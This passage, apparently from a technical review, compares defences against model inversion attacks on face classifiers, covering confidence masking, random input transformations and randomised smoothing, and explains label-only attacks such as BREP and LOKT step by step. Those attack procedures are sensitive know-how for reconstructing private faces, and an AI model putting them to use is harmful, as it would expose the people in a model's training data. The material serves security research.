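The PURIFIER experiments also tested MemGuard, which adds noise designed to fool a membership classifier. MemGuard raised the decoder's error only from 0.0114 to 0.0117. Noise designed against one attacker may have almost no effect on another, so Wen, Yiu and Hui, in *Defending Against Model Inversion Attack by Adversarial Examples*, design theirs against the decoder.

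The defender first trains a substitute decoder on public data to imitate the attacker's. When a client sends a photograph, the defender runs the substitute on the score vector and compares its reconstruction with the photograph. The gradient shows which way to change each logit to make the reconstruction worse. The defender moves every logit a fixed amount in that direction and repeats this ten times, scaling back any change that exceeds the distortion budget. Because the defender changes the logits, the softmax always turns the result into valid probabilities.

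Suppose following the gradient lowers Ada's logit and raises the other two by 0.4 per step, the step size used for faces. One step changes the logits from 4, 2 and 1 to 3.6, 2.4 and 1.4, and the scores to 0.708, 0.213 and 0.078. After three steps, Ada's logit would be 2.8 and Ben's 3.2, which would change the label. A correction then adds 0.4 to Ada's logit to bring it level with Ben's.

On FaceScrub, the noise raised decoder error from 0.0126 to 0.2453 while test accuracy stayed at 81.52%. That error is far higher than the 0.0420 Yang and colleagues got from labels alone on the same kind of task. The noise removed information and also led the decoder to produce the wrong image. Wen and colleagues call the distortion minor and report it as 2.24. They probably measured it on the logits, since the absolute differences between two score vectors can't add up to more than 2.

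They also tested an attacker who knew the method and its settings and trained the decoder on vectors with this kind of noise. The error fell from 0.2453 to 0.0271, so about 94% of the protection disappeared. The new error was still twice the error with no defence, but well below the error when only the label was released.

Wen and colleagues then strengthened the defence. Giving the substitute decoder the same training as the attacker's raised the error to 0.1657, and taking larger steps instead raised it to 0.0562. They do not report retraining the attacker's decoder against either version. The first result showed how much such retraining can undo, so these two figures are weak evidence of how well the defence would work against a determined attacker.

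### Noise that spoils the decoder's training

An attacker who collects training data from a defended service gets altered score vectors from the start. *Defending Against Neural Network Model Inversion Attacks via Data Poisoning* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds noise meant to make the attacker train a bad decoder, while Wen and colleagues' noise exploits the weaknesses of an existing decoder.

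The ideal noise would be whatever leaves the fully trained decoder with the largest error on the private photographs. Finding it would mean training a new decoder for every noise pattern the defender considered, which would take far too long. Zhou and colleagues instead use a substitute decoder and compare two gradients. One, $g_{\text{train}}$, is the gradient the decoder would follow when learning from the altered vectors. The other, $g_{\text{def}}$, is the one it would follow if its aim were to reconstruct the private photographs badly. The defender adjusts the noise to minimise

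$$1-\frac{\langle g_{\text{def}},\,g_{\text{train}}\rangle}{\lVert g_{\text{def}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{train}}\rVert}$$

This is zero when the gradients point the same way. The attacker's ordinary training then makes the decoder worse at the task that matters.

In the main face test, the private classifier recognised 100 people from FaceScrub, and the attacker trained a decoder on photographs of 100 others. The noise cut attack accuracy from 32.3% to 5.1% and left the classifier's test accuracy at 94.8%. The average Euclidean distance between the true and released vectors was only 0.0034. Zhou and colleagues also tried changing the labels of a small share of the answers. This reduced attack accuracy only to 30.3% and lowered the classifier's accuracy by four percentage points.

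The protection depended heavily on how well the defender guessed the attacker's network, which the attacker can choose freely without knowing any details of the defence. When the defender's substitute had five layers and the attacker's decoder had six, attack accuracy was 20.5%, compared with 33.7% with no defence. Against a diffusion model, a very different kind of image generator, the noise lowered attack accuracy on MNIST by only 7 to 11 percentage points.

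Zhou and colleagues' tests against an attacker who knew the defence were less demanding. The attacker either added more random noise to the vectors or put them through another softmax, and both weakened the attack. They do not report trying a more obvious response, which is to round the scores. Rounding to two decimal places would mostly remove changes of about 0.003, and perhaps their poisoning effect. They also did not test a query-by-query search, which changes this small would hardly affect.

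They also compared three of these methods on Fashion-MNIST:

| Mask | Attack accuracy | Distance between true and released scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 0 |
| Noise against a trained decoder | 47.6% | 0.0011 |
| Noise that poisons training | 40.1% | 0.0002 |
| One-parameter method | 20.0% | 0.973 |

The one-parameter method reduced the attacker to guessing among the classifier's five classes. Yet the method always leaves the true top class in first place, so an attacker could have named the class by reading the vector. The decoder failed to use this information, which fits the training failure that Ye and colleagues reported.

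### Stealthy Shield Defense

Masks designed against decoders don't address attacks that search for a face. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Shield Defense*, designed a mask against attackers who query the model and use its answers, either scores or only labels, to improve a face.

They start from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $X$ be the image, $Y$ its true class and $\hat Y$ the model's prediction. An operator could lower $I(X;\hat Y)$, the information that the prediction gives about the image, but a model for which it was zero would be useless. An inversion attack works on one class at a time, so what helps the attacker is the difference between one image of Ada and another. Zhuang and colleagues therefore minimise the conditional mutual information, which is what the prediction reveals about the image when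 the class is already known. They prove that

$$I(X;\hat Y\mid Y)=I(X;\hat Y)-I(\hat Y;Y)$$

Lowering the left side favours predictions that depend less on the details of the image and more on its true class.

Written out, this quantity is the average divergence between each image's score vector and the mean vector for its class. It would be zero if every image of Ada produced the same scores. The defence therefore pulls each answer towards a class average, in four steps:

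1. It picks a class $y$ at random, with probabilities given by the softmax of the scores divided by a temperature of 0.1. For Ada's photograph, it picks Ada 99.9% of the time.
2. It looks up $q_y$, the average score vector for that class, which the operator has computed beforehand from photographs not used in training.
3. It computes the entropy $H$ of the true scores, a measure of how undecided the model is. For Ada's photograph, $H$ is 0.52.
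4. It finds the vector $p$ closest to the average within a distortion budget:

$$\min_p\ \sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_{y,i}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i\lvert p_i-f_i(x)\rvert\le\varepsilon H$$

The released scores must also be valid probabilities. Multiplying the budget for changing the scores by their entropy allows large changes to uncertain predictions but very small changes to confident ones.

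Suppose Ada's average vector is 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.35, as in the CelebA tests. The budget is then 0.18, and the service releases 0.936, 0.039 and 0.026 instead of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. A procedure called water-filling finds the exact solution. It uses half the budget to raise the scores lowest relative to the average, as water fills the deepest parts of a basin first, and the other half to lower the scores highest relative to the average. The procedure added 2.5% to 7.4% to the computing time.

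The optimisation doesn't require the top class to stay the same. For a face with scores of 0.45 for Ada, 0.40 for Ben and 0.15 for Cleo, the defence picks Ben 37% of the time. When it does, if Ben's average scores are 0.95 for Ben and 0.03 for Ada, the service releases 0.273 for Ada, 0.577 for Ben and 0.150 for Cleo, which changes the label from Ada to Ben. Faces like this one lie near the boundary between two classes, where an attacker with label-only access gets most of the useful information.

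### Results against searches

Zhuang and colleagues tested the defence on faces of 64 by 64 pixels, with a generator trained on the Flickr photographs. The attackers tried to reconstruct the faces of 100 people, five times each. MIRROR and C2FMI are genetic searches that use the scores. BREP and LOKT use only labels. BREP moves a face away from the class boundary, while LOKT trains copies of the model and attacks those. The table gives attack accuracy without and with the defence.

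| Attack | Answers used | CelebA, ResNet-152 | FaceScrub, ResNet-152 | FaceScrub, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRROR | Scores | 18.0% → 3.2% | 55.2% → 32.2% | 29.0% → 16.4% |
| C2FMI | Scores | 5.8% → 1.2% | 19.6% → 1.6% | 12.8% → 3.2% |
| BREP | Labels | 26.8% → 1.8% | 50.6% → 9.2% | 28.2% → 10.8% |
| LOKT | Labels | 50.2% → 1.2% | 90.2% → 15.8% | 75.8% → 24.0% |

A fifth attack, RLBMI, uses reinforcement learning and the model's confidence scores. Its accuracy on CelebA fell from 44% to 21%, with one reconstruction per person. In a smaller test on 20 people with larger images, MIRROR's accuracy fell from 32% to 17%.

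The defence also had a cost for clients:

| Model | Test accuracy without → with the defence | Average distortion, out of a possible 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-152 | 92.1% → 87.1% | 0.191 |
| FaceScrub, ResNet-152 | 98.2% → 97.0% | 0.055 |
| FaceScrub, VGG-16 | 91.8% → 89.3% | 0.176 |

Zhuang and colleagues compared Stealthy Shield with four defences that retrain the model, tuned to similar accuracy. Stealthy Shield had the lowest distortion in every case and nearly always the lowest attack accuracy, though the margin was sometimes small. Against MIRROR on the FaceScrub ResNet, attack accuracy was 32.2% with Stealthy Shield and 34.4% with the best retrained model.

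Stealthy Shield's largest reductions were against the label-only attacks, apparently because it gives some wrong labels. On the CelebA model, it and PURIFIER did about equally well against the attacks that use scores, with PURIFIER holding MIRROR to 3.6% and C2FMI to 0.6%. But under PURIFIER the label-only attacks BREP and LOKT still reached 22.8% and 40.2%, not far below their results with no defence. PURIFIER normally leaves the label of a generated face unchanged, so a label-only attacker usually gets the same answers as before. Stealthy Shield lowered test accuracy on this model by five percentage points, and PURIFIER lowered it even more, to 84.5%.

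The distortion is also uneven, despite its low average. Because the budget grows with the entropy, the changes fall mostly on uncertain answers, which a careful client most needs to read correctly. In the example above, a near tie between Ada and Ben became a lead of 30 percentage points for Ben. A client who sends near ties to a person for review would not have sent this one.

Zhuang and colleagues did not test the defence against an attacker who knew of it, but they describe one who sends the same image repeatedly, counts the different answers and works back to the original scores. To prevent this, they propose deriving the random choice from a hash of the image, though they did not test this either. They would use a type of hash that usually gives similar images the same value, so that small changes to the image don't produce a fresh choice.

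## The case for transforming inputs and combining the answers

A mask changes the classifier's answer. An operator can also change the image before classifying it, for example by cropping it or adding noise, and can vary the change with each query. Mild changes do clients little harm, because a slightly cropped photograph of Ada still looks like Ada.

Transforming inputs can hinder an attacker in two ways, which partly conflict. If the service classifies one randomly altered copy of the image per query, an attacker who compares two answers can't tell how much of the difference comes from the change they made and how much from chance. If the service classifies many copies and returns the most common label, most of this randomness disappears, and any protection has to come from the label no longer responding to small changes in the image.

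### One random change per query

Let $f$ be the classifier and $t$ a transformation that the service picks at random for each query. The attacker then gets $f(t(x))$ instead of $f(x)$. For a loss $L$, the chain rule gives the gradient

$$\nabla_x L(f(t(x)))=J_t(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_u L(f(u))\Big|_{u=t(x)}$$

where $J_t(x)$ records how much each pixel of the altered image depends on each pixel of the original. A new $t$ changes the image at which the classifier's gradient is taken, and also how that gradient maps back to the original pixels. If $t$ crops away the top of the picture, the gradient for the pixels there is zero. If the next $t$ mirrors the picture, the gradient for Ada's left eye comes from the classifier's response to an eye on the other side of the face. Two successive gradients can therefore point in quite different directions, even if the attacker hasn't changed the image.

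A black-box attacker has to estimate the gradient from pairs of queries. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) studies what happens when the service adds fresh Gaussian noise to every query. Suppose the attacker raises and lowers pixel value $i$ by $h$, and the service adds noise of size $\nu$. The difference between the two scores is roughly

$$2h\,g_i+\nu\, g\cdot(v_1-v_2)$$

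where $g$ is the true gradient and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two random noise patterns. The attacker wants $2h\,g_i$, which comes from one value, but the noise term adds up contributions from all of them. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values. If $h$ equals $\nu$, the noise term is typically about 78 times as large as the part the attacker wants.

*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) also finds that such estimates do not converge to the true gradient. It adds that noise disrupts attacks that use only labels, because these attacks work close to a class boundary, where a little noise can change the label.

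As with rounding, an attack that changes the whole face at once is weakened much less. Each step changes thousands of values, so the part of the difference that the attacker wants can be at least as large as the noise.

### How much the gradients disagree

The best measurements of this disagreement come from Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*. They designed their method, BaRT, to defend against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. For each image, BaRT picks up to ten of 25 kinds of transformation at random and applies them one after another. The transformations include swirling the image, saving it as a low-quality JPEG, reducing its colours and cropping up to 50 pixels from each edge.

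Raff and colleagues attacked 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of pictures of everyday objects, taking 40 gradient steps for each. They measured the cosine similarity between successive steps, ignoring its sign. A value of one means two steps lie along the same line, and zero means they are at right angles.

| Transformations per image | Average similarity of successive steps |
|---|---|
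| 0 | 0.283 |
| 1 | 0.374 |
| 3 | 0.109 |
| 5 | 0.066 |
| 10 | 0.016 |

A single transformation did not make the steps less similar. With ten, the steps were almost unrelated, even though the attackers averaged 40 random draws to compute each gradient. Their similarity was still about eight times that of two random directions in an image of this size, so the gradients may have kept a little useful information. The comparison with zero transformations is not entirely like for like, because Raff and colleagues retrained the network on transformed images in every other case.

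The defence made the classifier harder to fool. According to NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, an article on the project, the attack reduced an undefended network's accuracy from 76% to zero. The team could defeat each of the 25 transformations when it was used alone. With ten transformations, accuracy under attack was 36%, but accuracy on unaltered photographs was only 65%. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* later described a much stronger attack on such defences.

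### How much of this applies to inversion

Most of the evidence for transforming inputs comes from research on adversarial examples. The survey by Zhou and colleagues describes query-time defences as altering the model's outputs. *Random Erasing vs. Model Inversion* (2024) uses random changes to images to defend against inversion, but applies them during training, which produces a different model.

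Someone making an adversarial example also has to keep the change small, and a small pattern of altered pixels may not survive a crop followed by a swirl. An inversion attacker can change the whole face to make it look like Ada. A good likeness should survive the same transformations as a real photograph of her, which the service must still recognise to work for its clients. PPA itself uses random crops to separate true likenesses from accidental matches. BaRT's results show that random transformations can scramble gradients, but they probably overstate how much this would hinder inversion.

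One argument from that field applies to inversion without new experiments. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues point out in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that a classifier that gives the same answer for every transformed copy of an input gives the attacker exactly what an undefended one would. But operators want their classifier's answers to be as consistent as possible, because otherwise clients get wrong answers, and they usually make them more consistent by training the classifier on transformed images.

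Gao and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a classifier that sorts single numbers into two classes. One class is centred on 1 and the other on −1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier goes by the number's sign. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1 to each input. If that number also has a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker can shift inputs by up to 0.5, their formulas give these results:

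| Classifier | Accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 85.7% |
| The same, after retraining | 76.0% | 83.9% |
| The same, with retraining and a vote over many copies | 84.1% | 82.2% |

Each step that restores accuracy removes some of the protection, and taking a vote among the answers removes the rest. The same thing happened with real images when Gao and colleagues retrained a network for a smaller version of BaRT. Its accuracy rose above 90%, but attacks then succeeded nearly every time. They conclude that random transformations mainly hinder attackers who can send few queries or know little about the transformations.

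### What a vote changes

In the example, the vote produced the same labels as the undefended classifier because the boundary between the classes was a single point. The same is true of any flat boundary in more dimensions. A deep network's boundaries are curved and irregular, so a vote can change the labels of some images.

Randomised smoothing is the best-understood defence of this kind. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define the smoothed classifier as

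$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ adds an independent random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, and $g$ returns the label that $f$ would give most often. Suppose $f$ gives the top label with probability $p$, which is above one half. Cohen and colleagues prove that $g$ returns the same label for every image within a distance

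$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

of the original. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between pixel values. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies. For $p = 0.99$ it is 2.33.

The proof uses the worst case, which is the classifier that labels 99% of the noisy copies as Ada but whose majority vote would change after the smallest move of the image. That classifier has a flat boundary $2.33\sigma$ from the image. If the attacker moves the image a distance $d$ straight towards the boundary, the share of copies labelled Ada falls to $\Phi(2.33-d/\sigma)$. The share reaches one half when $d$ is $2.33\sigma$, and only then can another label win the vote. With any other classifier that labels 99% of the copies as Ada, the attacker must move the image at least as far to change the vote.

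With $\sigma = 0.1$ on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, $R$ is about 0.23, which is very small for an image. If the change is spread evenly over the 12,288 values of a 64-by-64 colour picture, each value can change by about 0.002, or roughly half a brightness level in an ordinary digital photograph. The noise has a typical length of 11, nearly 50 times $R$.

Within this radius the label can't change, but the vote shares can. If the attacker moves the image by 0.1, Ada's share could fall from 99% to 91%. A service that returned vote shares would therefore still reveal which direction was better, and one that averaged the scores of the noisy copies might too. The flattening works fully only if the service returns just the label.

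The operator also has to estimate $p$ from a limited number of copies. Even if all 100 copies get the same label, the operator can be 99% confident only that $p$ is at least 0.955, which makes $R$ 0.17 instead of 0.23. It would take 459 copies, all with the same label, to certify an $R$ of 0.23.

Smoothing also tends to reduce accuracy. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean images may not recognise noisy ones. Even so, accuracy on ImageNet was 67% with $\sigma = 0.25$ and 44% with $\sigma = 1$. Combining answers over milder transformations reduces accuracy less, but may also protect less. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test Time Transformation Ensembling* (2021) combines the answers for crops and mirror images without retraining, and reports improvements in adversarial robustness of 2.04% and 1.29% on two datasets of small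 images.

### The guarantee in Robust Privacy

Jiankai Jin and colleagues at 360 AI Security Lab apply this radius to privacy in *Robust Privacy*. By their definition, an input $x$ has $R$-robust privacy if

$$f(x')=f(x)\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x'-x\rVert\le R$$

Someone who knows only the label then can't tell $x$ from any other input within that radius. A radius from randomised smoothing is valid with probability at least $1-\alpha$, where the operator chooses $\alpha$.

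This guarantee protects a client's input. In one test, the attacker knew everything about a person except their age and tried to infer it from the label. The ages compatible with the label spanned a median of 23.5 years without the defence and 27.7 years with smoothing at $\sigma = 0.6$ and 5,000 copies. Accuracy with smoothing was 92.9%.

In an inversion attack, the attacker made the input and already knows it. The attacker is trying to learn what Ada looks like, and the definition doesn't limit how much they can learn about her appearance by combining many labels. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether smoothing protects the training data.

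### The inversion test

Jin and colleagues tested smoothing against BREP, the label-only attack that Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*. The target was FaceNet64, a network trained to recognise 1,000 people from CelebA. The attacker tried to reconstruct the faces of 100 of them, and the researchers evaluated the results with a separate FaceNet classifier.

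The test also included two other defences, DP-SGD and randomised response. DP-SGD limits how much each example can change the model during training and adds noise to the updates. Randomised response returns the true label with a fixed probability and a random wrong one otherwise. The smoothing results below use 100 noisy copies per query.

| Defence | Accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
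| Smoothing, σ = 0.03 | 100% | 44% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.05 | 98.4% | 21% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.06 | 95.0% | 17% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.08 | 81.6% | 8% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.1 | 59.4% | 4% |
| DP-SGD, least noise | 97.3% | 44% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 61.7% | 17% |
| Randomised response, 95% true labels | 95.4% | 71% |

On these figures, smoothing is clearly the best of the three. The setting that cuts attack accuracy from 73% to 4% also makes the service give the wrong name for two photographs in five. Smoothing at $\sigma = 0.05$ is more useful, since it cuts attack accuracy by more than two-thirds and reduces the service's accuracy only slightly.

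That loss may be larger in practice, because the accuracy of 98.4%, and the 100% at $\sigma = 0.03$, are best cases. Jin and colleagues measured accuracy on 1,000 photographs, one for each person, all of which the undefended model labelled correctly. According to the first version of their paper, they chose the photograph of each person that FaceNet64 labelled most confidently. Such photographs are the least likely to get a new label when the service adds noise. On ordinary CelebA test photographs, the undefended ResNet-152 described earlier was right only 91.8% of the time.

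The comparison with DP-SGD provides little evidence about differential privacy as a guarantee, because the privacy budget $\varepsilon$ was between 3.25 million and 115 million in these tests. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is meaningless at such values, but argue that more noise would mainly have lowered accuracy further.

Randomised response probably did badly because BREP can tolerate a few wrong labels. BREP evaluates a face using the labels of 32 variations of it. If the service independently gives each query a 5% chance of a false label, all 32 labels are true about one time in five, and the attack can keep trying.

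### Why the attack failed

Cohen and colleagues' procedure refuses to answer when the vote is too close. With 100 copies per image, this happened for 12% of ImageNet photographs. Jin and colleagues instead returned the majority label every time, without checking whether it had a valid certificate. This was sensible, since an attack that failed only because of refusals would show little about smoothing. But the formal guarantee doesn't cover their results, which measure the effect of voting.

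Jin and colleagues attribute the results to the flat region around each image. BREP looks for variations of a face that get a different label, and there are none inside that region. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The certified radius at $\sigma = 0.1$ is at most about 0.23 for typical values of $p$, while changing every pixel value by 0.01 produces a change of length 1.1. BREP varies the latent code, which changes the face itself, so its variations almost certainly lie far outside the radius. BREP also tries larger variations when all the current ones get the target's label.

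The noise may instead have changed which faces the model labels as Ada. Jin and colleagues do not report retraining FaceNet64 on noisy photographs, and its accuracy of 59% at $\sigma = 0.1$ shows that the noise disrupted it badly. An attack that finds the middle of a distorted class would produce a face that looks less like Ada. Kahla and colleagues found that BREP did better against more accurate models.

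Jin and colleagues reply that using more copies improved both accuracy and privacy. At $\sigma = 0.08$, going from 10 copies to 100 raised accuracy from 78.3% to 81.6% and lowered attack accuracy from 12% to 8%. If the defence worked only by making the model worse, the attack should have done better against the more accurate version. The result also suggests that randomness in the answers is not what stops the attack, because a vote over 100 copies is less random than a vote over 10. But with 100 target people, the difference is only four faces, which could easily be chance. Repeating the test with a network trained on noisy photographs, and measuring its accuracy on ordinary ones, would help separate the two explanations.

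### Attacks that the test left out

Jin and colleagues ran BREP with the settings its creators recommend for undefended models, and they report no adaptive attack. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could start with larger variations of the face, use more than 32 of them, or average over the noise. The 4% figure therefore applies to an attacker who proceeds as if the service had no defence.

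Jin and colleagues also found a possible way around smoothing when they tested it against a model extraction attack that needs only labels, using a classifier of small pictures from CIFAR-10. The attacker's copy became less accurate as $\sigma$ increased, but so did the original. They conclude that smoothing can hide detail around a single input but doesn't stop an attacker from learning the model's overall behaviour from many queries.

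This matters for inversion because LOKT also relies on copying the target model. LOKT did better than BREP against the undefended models in the Stealthy Shield tests. A test of smoothing against LOKT would be more informative than another test against BREP.

### The cost of each query

Smoothing multiplies the computation by the number of copies. With 100 copies of an ImageNet picture, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per prediction. At that rate, a service that answers a million queries a day would need about 42 hours of processing, compared with about 25 minutes if it classified each picture once. Certifying a radius took 110 seconds per picture with 100,000 copies. NVIDIA puts the time for BaRT with several transformations at a few hundred milliseconds per image.

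The operator can save money by using fewer copies. At $\sigma = 0.1$, ten copies held BREP to 6%, against 4% with 100. But the operator can certify almost nothing with ten copies, because even if they all agreed, the certified radius at 99% confidence would be only 0.03.

The operator has to do the extra computation even when the client is an attacker. Kahla and colleagues report that BREP needs 10,000 to 16,000 queries per person. If the service classified 100 transformed copies of each query, it would run its classifier 1 million to 1.6 million times during an attack on one face, while the attacker would send no more queries than before.

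## Can an attacker succeed with labels alone?

Critics of confidence masking argue that it can't stop an attack that doesn't use the scores. If the mask always leaves the top class unchanged, an attacker can read only that class and reconstruct whatever they could from a service that returns only labels.

No label-preserving mask can therefore protect better than releasing the label alone. Some masks appear to because the attacker in the test used the masked scores, when ignoring them would have worked better. For example, a decoder given scores masked with Wen and colleagues' noise had a far larger error than a decoder given only labels on a similar task. The limit doesn't apply to defences that change some labels, such as Stealthy Shield and randomised smoothing.

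How much the argument matters in practice depends on how well label-only attacks work and how many queries they need. If reconstructing one face took a billion queries, masking the confidence scores well would still be worthwhile.

### The precedent in membership inference

Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues named confidence masking in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2021) and used this argument against it. The defences they studied were meant to prevent membership inference by disguising the model's higher confidence in its training records.

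The simplest label-only attack guesses that any record the model gets wrong was not in the training set. If half the records tested come from that set, the guess is right with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{\text{training accuracy}-\text{test accuracy}}{2}$$

For a model with a training accuracy of 100% and a test accuracy of 78%, this is 61%.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues did better by measuring how much they could change a record before its label changed. In logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, this distance gives the same information as the score. The model computes

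$$h(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

where $w$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant. The distance from $x$ to the boundary between the classes is $(w\cdot x+b)/\lVert w\rVert$, so a higher score always means a greater distance. Deep networks aren't linear, but they behave roughly as if they were in the neighbourhood of a typical input. An attacker can estimate the distance by adding random noise to many copies of the record and counting how many keep their label. A more precise method starts from an image with a different label and moves along the boundary towards the record.

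On images, the precise method did at least as well as an attack that used the full score vector. On other kinds of data, the noise method used 10,000 queries and came within four percentage points of score-based attacks. MemGuard, which disguises the scores, made almost no difference to the label-only attacks. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found only two defences that clearly reduced the leak, both applied during training: differential privacy and strong regularisation, which penalises large weights.

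Their models had small training sets and overfitted heavily, which makes membership easier to detect. The attacker also already had the record, so the task was easier than inversion. The result shows that labels can reveal hidden confidence, but not that an attacker can use them to reconstruct a face with reasonable effort.

### Moving away from the boundary

BREP, the attack by Kahla and colleagues, applies the same idea to inversion. It relies on the assumption that a face looks more like Ada the farther it is inside the boundary of her class. Ideally, the attacker would maximise the margin, which is Ada's score minus the highest score for anyone else. For Ada's photograph the margin is 0.844 − 0.114, or 0.730. But a label reveals only whether the margin is positive, so the attacker has to find where it changes sign.

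The attack works on the latent code of a generator trained on public faces:

1. The attacker generates random faces until the service labels one as Ada. This face is usually a poor likeness.
2. The attacker picks 32 random points on a sphere around its latent code, generates a face from each and asks the service for the labels.
3. If some of the faces aren't labelled as Ada, the attacker moves the code away from them. If the new code's face loses the label, the attacker cancels the move and tries 32 new points.
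4. If all 32 faces are labelled as Ada, the attacker saves the code, makes the radius of the sphere 1.3 times as large and goes back to step 2.

The search ends after 1,000 rounds without success at the current radius. The result is the code with the largest sphere whose tested points were all labelled as Ada.

The formula for each move is

$$z\leftarrow z+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Phi(z+Ru_n)\,u_n$$

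where $z$ is the current code, $R$ is the radius, $N$ is the number of probes and $u_n$ is the direction of probe $n$, a vector of length one. $\Phi$ is 0 if the probe's face is labelled as Ada and −1 if it isn't. The step size $\alpha$ is a third of the radius, up to a maximum of 3.

Suppose that the latent code has only two numbers, currently (5, 5), that the radius is 2, and that the attacker uses four probes:

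| Probe | Direction | Label | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 5) | (1, 0) | Ben | (−1, 0) |
| (5, 7) | (0, 1) | Cleo | (0, −1) |
| (3, 5) | (−1, 0) | Ada | (0, 0) |
| (5, 3) | (0, −1) | Ada | (0, 0) |

The contributions average (−0.25, −0.25). Multiplying by a step size of 0.67 gives a move of about (−0.17, −0.17), so the new code is (4.83, 4.83), which is slightly further from both Ben and Cleo. If the next four probes all return Ada, the radius grows to 2.6.

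Kahla and colleagues prove that for a linear classifier, the average direction of these moves approaches the true gradient of the margin as the radius grows. For a deep network, a larger radius helps only up to a point, because the boundary is curved.

Their records of an attack on FaceNet64, which targeted 300 of its 1,000 people, show how the portraits improved. The query counts below assume 33 queries per round (one for each of the 32 probes and one to check the new code) and exclude the queries used to find a starting face.

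| Radius | People who reached it | Average queries to reach it | Attack accuracy at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 100% | 1,200 | 23% |
| 4.4 | 100% | 5,200 | 56% |
| 7.4 | 100% | 11,100 | 72% |
| 9.7 | 97% | 16,600 | 78% |
| 12.6 | 71% | 24,600 | 80% |
| 16.3 | 20% | 31,000 | 70% |

Accuracy falls at the largest radii, probably because the search starts to exploit quirks of the target model. The attacker can't detect this, because they have neither photographs of Ada nor a separate classifier to check the portrait.

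The usual figure of 10,000 to 16,000 queries per person matches the middle of the table, but a complete run averages about 56,000. That average includes the rounds in Kahla and colleagues' records plus the last 1,000 rounds, which use about 33,000 queries and only confirm that the search is stuck. An attacker who stopped at a radius of 7.4 would get most of the accuracy with about a fifth of the queries.

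### Recovering a score from the error rate

In *Label-only Model Inversion Attack*, Ye and colleagues take a different approach and estimate the hidden score, so that they can give it to a decoder. The attacker collects pictures of the target person, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and measures how often the service gets the label wrong. If this error rate is $\mu$, the estimated distance to the boundary is

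$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, as in randomised smoothing. The formula gives the same number as the smoothing radius when $p = 1-\mu$, so the calculation that certifies a label's stability can also help an attacker estimate the model's confidence.

To turn the distance into a score, the attacker trains a small linear model to distinguish the target person from other people. If $w$ holds that model's weights, the estimated score is

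$$h=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)\,\lVert w\rVert\big)}$$

Suppose the service mislabels 10% of the noisy pictures of Ada, $\sigma$ is 1 and the weights have a length of 1.3. Ada's estimated score is 0.841. The attack divides the remainder equally among the other classes, so Ben and Cleo get 0.080 each. If the true scores were 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, the estimate would be very close for Ada but would not show that she looks more like Ben than like Cleo.

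The attacker repeats this for different groups of pictures and trains a decoder on the resulting vectors. Ye and colleagues compared it with decoders that had access to different parts of the true answer:

| What the decoder used | Error on handwritten digits | Error on FaceScrub |
|---|---|---|
| All the true scores | 0.841 | 0.179 |
| Only the true top score | 0.872 | 0.219 |
| A score estimated from labels | 0.873 | 0.221 |
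| A one for the predicted class and zeros elsewhere | 0.968 | 0.297 |

The estimated score was almost as useful as the true top score, so hiding the true one achieved very little in this test. Hiding the other scores made more difference. All four methods failed on CelebA and CIFAR-10.

This attack needs pictures of the person whose face it reconstructs. In the FaceScrub test, the attacker had about 20 of each person, mostly side views. The attack might help someone who had only seen Ada in profile, but it poses little threat to a person whose appearance the attacker doesn't know. When Ye and colleagues used public pictures of other people instead, the decoder produced similar, average-looking faces for everyone. Their result is good evidence that an attacker can infer a top score from labels, but it does little to show that the attacker can use labels to reconstruct an unknown face.

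### Copying the model

In *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer*, Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023) use the labels to train a copy of the target model and then run a white-box attack on the copy. Their method, LOKT, starts by training three networks together. A generator makes a face from random numbers and a person's name. A discriminator tries to tell generated faces from real public ones, and a classifier attached to it learns to name people as the target model does.

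At first, a face that the generator makes for "Ada" looks nothing like her. The service might label it as Ben, and the classifier then learns to label this face as Ben too. The generator learns from the classifier's response how to make a face that is more likely to be labelled as Ada. As training continues, the service more and more often labels the face as the person the attacker asked for.

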